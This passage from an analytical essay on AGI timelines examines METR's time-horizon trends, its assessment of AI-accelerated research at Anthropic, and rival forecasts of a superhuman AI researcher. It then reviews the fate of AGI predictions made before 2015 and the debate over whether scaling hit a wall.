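METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so if the horizon doubles every four months, this uncertainty alone spans more than 14 months of progress.

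The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the worked example, that would move the date by about five months. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could still bias the doubling time.

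Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks get for AIs as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time calculated partly from this easier range may therefore be too short for later progress.

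The tasks are also easier to define and check than most work. METR compares the times humans take on its tasks to those of a new hire or a freelancer without background knowledge of a project. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software and both double every four months, it will reach any given threshold in that field about 27 months later. Such a lag would delay minimal AGI, which requires success in every cognitive field.

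### METR's study of Anthropic

Some forecasters look at the pace of AI research. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, extrapolating a steady trend will give dates that are too late. The best public evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026).

METR had access to Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's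 work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.9 means the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace, whereas 1.1 means the pace hardly changed.

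Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

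The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that if only the public models are counted, a single jump at Mythos could explain the data without any lasting change of pace. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but said this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*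 (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a description of what was missing. So outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the step that matters most to a forecast.

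A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds a little support. It found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low.

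### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling productivity

The AI Futures Project converted METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 caused by AI alone. One way to get that number is to take 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Speeding up the overall pace this much requires making each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using the case in which AI doubles the overall pace.

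Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute growth doesn't speed up, any acceleration has to come from algorithms. Suppose each normally provides half of the progress. Algorithmic progress must then be three times as fast to double the overall rate, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If algorithms normally provide two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's numbers.

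Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, researchers' work must therefore speed up four to nine times for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. By the same calculation, an overall speed-up of 1.7 times requires researchers' work to speed up about four to six times.

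Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore thinks the necessary speed-up may now be about tenfold, meaning each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is more useful than having ten researchers who must coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up from the company's internal models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts both the reported speed-up and the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic's experiment compute were twice its trend level, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without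 any extra help from AI. Cotra's assumptions give a 1.2 to 1.3 times speed-up. If the effects multiply, AI would then have to explain a speed-up of about 1.5 times, rather than the full 1.9.

The reported 12-fold speed-up came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

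OpenAI's figure is more meaningful than an emoji poll because people had to consider a trade. However, it measures the gain over an older AI, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever that model already contributed. It also comes from a different company, and Tadepalli expects the true gain at Anthropic to be somewhat higher. The objection makes a tenfold speed-up doubtful, but it doesn't show that AI's contribution is small.

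### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The group's original model used time horizons to set how much computing power and algorithmic progress an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 the group added a method that uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't speed them up, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

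Kokotajlo started from an uplift of 2, required an uplift of 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic survey, with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives May 2027. Starting from 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo found credible, with his five-month doubling time gives May 2030.

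Lifland and colleagues accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but replied that this affects the growth rate only if the overestimate is getting larger. That is a fair answer about the growth rate, but the date also depends on the starting level, which an overestimate would make too high.

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. One uses research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate. Another uses Tom Davidson's simple model of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating its own development through better software alone.

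| Method | How it works | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Continues the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | Continues the exponential growth in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Continues the trend in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
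| Uplift per ECI point | Continues the growth in how much extra speed each ECI point brings | December 2027 using staff reports; July 2027 if meaningful automation began only within the past year |
| Davidson's model | Assumes a software-only singularity, with superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
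| Filtered model with an extra condition | Also requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves. Filtering removes the simulations that are inconsistent with METR's estimate, and the forecast is based on when an SAR arrives in those that remain. These tend to start with better research taste. In the median one, AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026. The simulations also include the further speed-up from automating more research, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out.

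The result is sensitive to the extra condition. If the speed-up was already 1.2 in May, it took longer to reach 1.7 than in most of the simulations that passed the first filter, so the model projects slower growth afterwards.

The methods agree more closely than we would expect if they were independent. Several rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' opinions, so if those are misleading, several dates will be wrong in the same direction. The filtered result also depends on a model in which a speed-up of 1.7 by November had been very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle why the model had been wrong, and they called their analysis of the error highly preliminary. They acknowledged that staff reports might be too optimistic, but thought that assuming exponential growth in uplift might be too conservative.

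### Cotra's extrapolation and its condition

Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. For it to compound, better AI must speed up research enough to produce still better AI sooner, even as new ideas get harder to find.

A toy calculation shows why the condition matters. Suppose AI research now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, so progress becomes infinitely fast within two years. If ideas instead get harder to find, so that each doubling of the pace needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes 12 months.

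In the first case, ten years' worth of progress takes about 23 months, and in the second it takes 30. A hundred years' worth takes 24 months in the first case and 67 in the second. The two cases look similar early on, so one year of faster progress is weak evidence about which applies. Cotra's date is earlier than either because this example uses arbitrary round numbers.

METR's report gives better support for Cotra's starting point, the current speed-up, than for her condition that the acceleration will compound. The public version includes an estimate of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the details about bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether it will compound. Cotra took no part in METR's study and did not see the unredacted report.

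Tadepalli offers some evidence against a runaway lead. Google DeepMind's public Gemini 4 models considerably narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, when the company should have fallen further behind if AI's help with research now decided who was ahead. Its own results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

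### Does benchmark progress measure progress toward AGI?

All these calculations depend on tests with clear answers. METR says it is uncertain how its 1.9 figure relates to wider real-world ability, and that Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of its benchmarks.

On 20 November, METR tried to widen the evidence by publishing results from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement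 learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which may be why progress is faster in coding and mathematics.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation from ECI scores gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and nine minutes. The four-month trend in the worked example would give about 6.5 hours on that date, which is still more than 30 times OpenAI's figure.

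If the worked example started from a 12-minute horizon in October 2026, reaching a working year would take 13.3 doublings. At four months each, that would take until early 2031 instead of mid-2029. The date could be later still, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

Naam lists three possible replies to this comparison: ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon of any length. The gap of more than a hundredfold may therefore exaggerate the difference in ability, but impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for the slower growth unless the mix of tasks changed. Naam wants Anthropic to publish comparable data, which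 would help test whether it is far ahead.

Even a correct date for an SAR would not establish when AGI will arrive. Tadepalli notes that many people with later timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but expect it to need new data from other fields before it can match experts there. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds about other fields. The AI Futures Model assumes that Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a further milestone on the same path, and much of the group's confidence that such AI could arrive before 2028 rests on this assumption.

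## What happened to the AGI predictions made before 2015?

The best-known early predictions of AGI all missed their deadlines, except Ray Kurzweil's, which isn't due until 2029. But several are narrower, vaguer or less reliably quoted than popular lists suggest, and people rarely quote the cautious predictions from the same years.

### Simon and Newell on chess and human work

In a talk from November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were among the founders of AI research, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", if the rules let it compete. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

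IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes. This took about 40 years instead of the predicted ten, a delay ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) of about four. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof clearly meets the prediction about theorems, almost 69 years after the talk, though some earlier computer proofs might also count. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score precisely.

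Simon and Newell reasoned from a handful of programs. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, one found proofs in logic, one played fair checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that such examples were "still very few", but he thought they showed that any large, fast computer could have intuition and insight. The inference from simple cases to hard ones failed. By October 1964 the best chess programs played little better than an advanced novice, according to *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune article (Burck, 1964). Simon stood by the forecast, which had three years left to run.

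Some early researchers also believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue proved them wrong when it beat the world champion but couldn't do much else. So even a correct prediction of when a computer would beat the champion would have been a poor guide to when AGI would arrive.

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the predictions within months. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) proposes a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be forecasters, which is never to make negative predictions. Simon still defended the predictions in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, telling the philosopher William Rapaport that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again.

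Simon also famously predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, dates this prediction to 1965, which gives a deadline of 1985. Luke Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of the original forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it in a 1960 essay, so the first deadline was 1980. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because Simon also predicted in the essay that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services.

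This context only partly excuses Simon's prediction. Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can keep it even if machines are able to do everything. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do every job, which is a weaker claim than HLMI's requirement that they do every job more cheaply, but by 1980 they were still not able to. His economic predictions did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that they "hold up remarkably well".

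### Good and the lizard

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, plus or minus ten years.

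Good's best-known forecast, from 1965, was milder. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he may have meant a probability of only 55%, and one miss can't refute a forecast like that.

Good's 1962 argument started from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only the last million, so he concluded that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as clever as a baby would then cost many times more, and one as clever as a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that a machine with ordinary human abilities could probably be made ultraintelligent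 for double the cost.

Progress stalled at the lizard stage. A historian quoted by Muehlhauser writes that Shakey, a celebrated robot built in California, "could barely negotiate straight corridors" around 1970. Good's deadlines passed before anyone could test the later steps of his argument, so the missed deadlines are evidence of how hard the early steps were, but they don't show how fast AI would improve itself afterwards.

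### What Minsky said, and what he may not have said

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". He cited programs that played games, learned to play them, solved abstract problems and handled some ordinary language. A generation is about 25 to 30 years, so his prediction should have come true by the 1990s, but it did not.

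Like Simon, he treated small demonstrations as the first stage of a general solution. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI lab was in "explosive growth" in 1974, but a few years later the methods weren't working on larger problems. The number of possibilities a program had to consider often grew too fast for computers to handle.

A 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach quotes Minsky making a more extreme prediction, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Of the famous early predictions, this is the closest to Legg's minimal AGI, but it is also the least reliable. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach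 also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

Minsky was optimistic in these years, but Muehlhauser could not establish exactly what Minsky expected in 1970. The Life quotation is disputed, so it should not count as a failed forecast. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists it without mentioning the dispute.

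### Moravec, Kurzweil and computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match his estimate for the human brain. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes him as confident in 1988 of "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010". Given how the site handles Minsky, that wording needs checking against Moravec's book. If the quotation is accurate, his prediction was wrong. Computing power kept growing exponentially, but researchers did not yet have the software that humanlike abilities also require.

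Ray Kurzweil also extrapolates computing power, but as part of a much wider pattern of accelerating change that includes biological evolution. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which, by 2029. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him calling this one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". The Archive also lists his failed prediction that computers would "routinely" pass the test by 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a "consistent" date of 2029.

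| Who, and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science "explodes" | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
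| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" (1990s) | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, if he said it |
| Moravec, 1988 (second-hand wording) | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Still open |

### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

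A few famous men may not be representative, so Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers had compiled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median answer. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions that were about superintelligence or about AI slightly below human level.

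Armstrong and Sotala found predictions more than 50 years apart, even among people they classed as experts. Predictions clustered 16 to 25 years after the date they were made, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) in that range. An even spread over the next 50 years would have put only 20% in a ten-year band. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were no different from non-expert ones or from those that had already failed.

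Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that their spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

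Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show whether AGI researchers know more than their colleagues or whether optimists are more likely to choose that field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that self-selection probably makes expert predictions too early, but can't determine by how much.

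AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, also cleaned the data. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't really about general AI, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Armstrong's midpoint rule can turn a prediction of AI "within 100 years" into 50 years, but it leaves "in about 100 years" at 100. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median moved from 2030 to 2037. Some of the cluster around 20 years may therefore come from the midpoint rule, which would record "within 40 years" as 20.

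Cleaning the data could not add predictions that people never published. MIRI thought the collection probably over-represented people who believed AI was imminent, because they had more reason to speak up. Surveys, which also ask people who would not have volunteered a date, give median dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012, in which Legg took part.

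The similarity between failed predictions and all predictions is also misleading. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2010, all of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two-thirds of the 20-year ones and one-third of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but a third of all predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this point and concludes that if failed predictions look like the whole set, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala had inferred.

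### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Good's predictions fit the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. He predicted it was about 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, although he described the target a little differently each time. In the cleaned dataset, the year a prediction was made barely correlates (0.13) with how far ahead the predicted date was. Predictions from before and after 2000 look similar, but most were made within about 20 years of one another, so they can't show that the pattern held for 60 years.

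The earliest predictions were more optimistic. All six made before 1980 put AGI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64.

Self-interest may explain why predicted dates stay a constant distance away, because a date 20 years away is close enough to attract attention and far enough away to be safe. Another explanation is the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the person's expected death. AI Impacts found essentially no correlation between people's age and how far away they predicted AI to be.

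A forecast that always puts AGI the same number of years away can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give even odds that it arrives within about 20 years (0.966 to the power 20 is about 0.5). They could say "20 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 without contradicting themselves, but they would have learned nothing from 40 years of research about how close AGI was.

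Legg's forecast has not followed this pattern, since his date has stayed near 2028 while the wait has shrunk.

### Was early optimism typical?

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Most early publications gave no dates, so most of the recorded predictions come from a few confident founders. Researchers with doubts may have seen less reason to publish them. After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions on narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against exaggerated expectations.

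The best evidence on ordinary researchers' predictions is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group was right, since more than 50 years meant after 2022.

Several well-known figures were cautious too:

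- Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He suspected that good pattern recognition would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job.
- John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky's and John McCarthy's optimistic arguments at a panel in 1961 and was unmoved. "Will I live so long?" he asked.
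- J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), expected people and computers to work as partners for perhaps 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".
- McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years" and needed conceptual breakthroughs. He may have been more optimistic earlier. By Moravec's account, he had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

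In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most detailed criticism. Muehlhauser judges it largely correct about the AI methods of the time, for roughly the right reasons, although Dreyfus sometimes wrote as if his objections applied to every digital computer. Other sceptics had worse arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube thought a theorem in logic ruled out machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why it didn't rule out human intelligence too.

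Even cautious researchers sometimes predicted dates that were too early. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, thought researchers had little prospect of copying the brain. But according to Burck, Samuel expected in 1964 that in "twenty years or so" businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and they still could not in 1984.

Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question in the 1960s for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He can't be sure, because he knows what happened later, and he describes his search as incomplete. Still, early optimism was prominent, but there is little evidence that most of the field shared it.

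### Were they always wrong, and are they wrong now?

The failure of past AGI predictions is weaker evidence against new ones than it sounds, because until AGI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed. Similarly, on the day before Deep Blue won, everyone who had named an earlier date for a computer chess champion had been wrong. Past failures still count for something, but how much depends on whether the new forecasts rest on the same reasoning. The failed predictions also leave out people who predicted a long wait, such as the 42% in the 1972 survey.

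Even leaders of the field, such as Simon and Minsky, made confident predictions about AGI that proved inaccurate. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts AGI in 20 years gets no such feedback. Vague wording makes it even harder to learn from past predictions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge.

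Forecasters in 2026 have much better evidence than Simon had in 1957. He had a few programs and no measured trend, whereas they have years of measurements, such as METR's time horizons. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power, investment and the relation between scale and performance informative, although they find other parts of AGI forecasting immature. A forecast of 2028 that uses such data may still be wrong, but it doesn't repeat Simon's argument.

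However, the 2027 dates still depend on a weak step in Simon and Newell's reasoning, from success on well-structured problems to success on ill-structured ones. Simon and Newell defined well-structured problems as those that people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, unlike ill-structured ones such as drafting a policy on sick leave. They saw that most important decisions in an organisation were ill-structured, but believed that computers were about to master them. Modern AI can draft the policy and can do far more with ill-structured problems than any program of 1957, but the trends behind the 2027 dates still come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

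## Was there a scaling wall, and what reasons for doubt remain?

Since 2022, critics have repeatedly argued that AI built on large neural networks was hitting a wall, and each time AI has kept improving. But people have meant several things by "wall", and in one sense the critics were right from the start. The better reasons to expect AGI later now concern particular abilities AI still lacks.

### What scaling means

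Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage they call pretraining. Scaling means doing this with a larger network, more text and more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' predictions improved smoothly as these inputs grew, and described the improvement with formulas known as scaling laws. A lab could therefore estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

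The same formulas show how much computing power each improvement takes. In Kaplan's results, prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11% (10 to the power −0.05 is 0.89), and the next 11% cut takes another tenfold increase. Halving the error takes about a million times as much. Labs kept adding computing power because a small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in useful abilities.

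People have used "wall" for three claims:

- Larger pretraining runs still help, but each gain costs more than the last.
- Pretraining alone will not produce AGI, however large it gets.
- AI progress as a whole is about to stall.

The claim about cost follows from the scaling laws. Neither of the other claims implies a stall, because developers can improve AI in ways other than pretraining.

### Marcus's essay of March 2022

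The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus popularized the phrase with his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observations that might stop holding. Larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, a person in a story drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues the story by writing that the person is now dead.

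The essay is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may" be running into scaling limits and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. He did argue that, but he also presented reasoning and common sense as areas where scaling was starting to fail, and models soon got much better at both.

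Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that METR's 50% time horizons for leading models rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or more than ten doublings.

Marcus's proposed remedy has held up better. He wanted to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules, and noted that a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one in a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack. Today's models write and run code and check proofs with symbolic software, and Marcus counts such systems as support for his view. They are a kind of hybrid, but a neural network decides when to use the symbolic tools, and the progress came from making that network much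 better.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that results from larger pretraining had levelled off. A month later he said at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the supply of internet text does not. Altman responded to the reports by saying "there is no wall".

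Both men could be right, since Sutskever was talking about pretraining and Altman about progress. That December, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much more training in reasoning. Using a lot of computing power per question, it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI also reported about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, of which earlier models had solved under 2%.

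### GPT-4.5 and the AAAI survey

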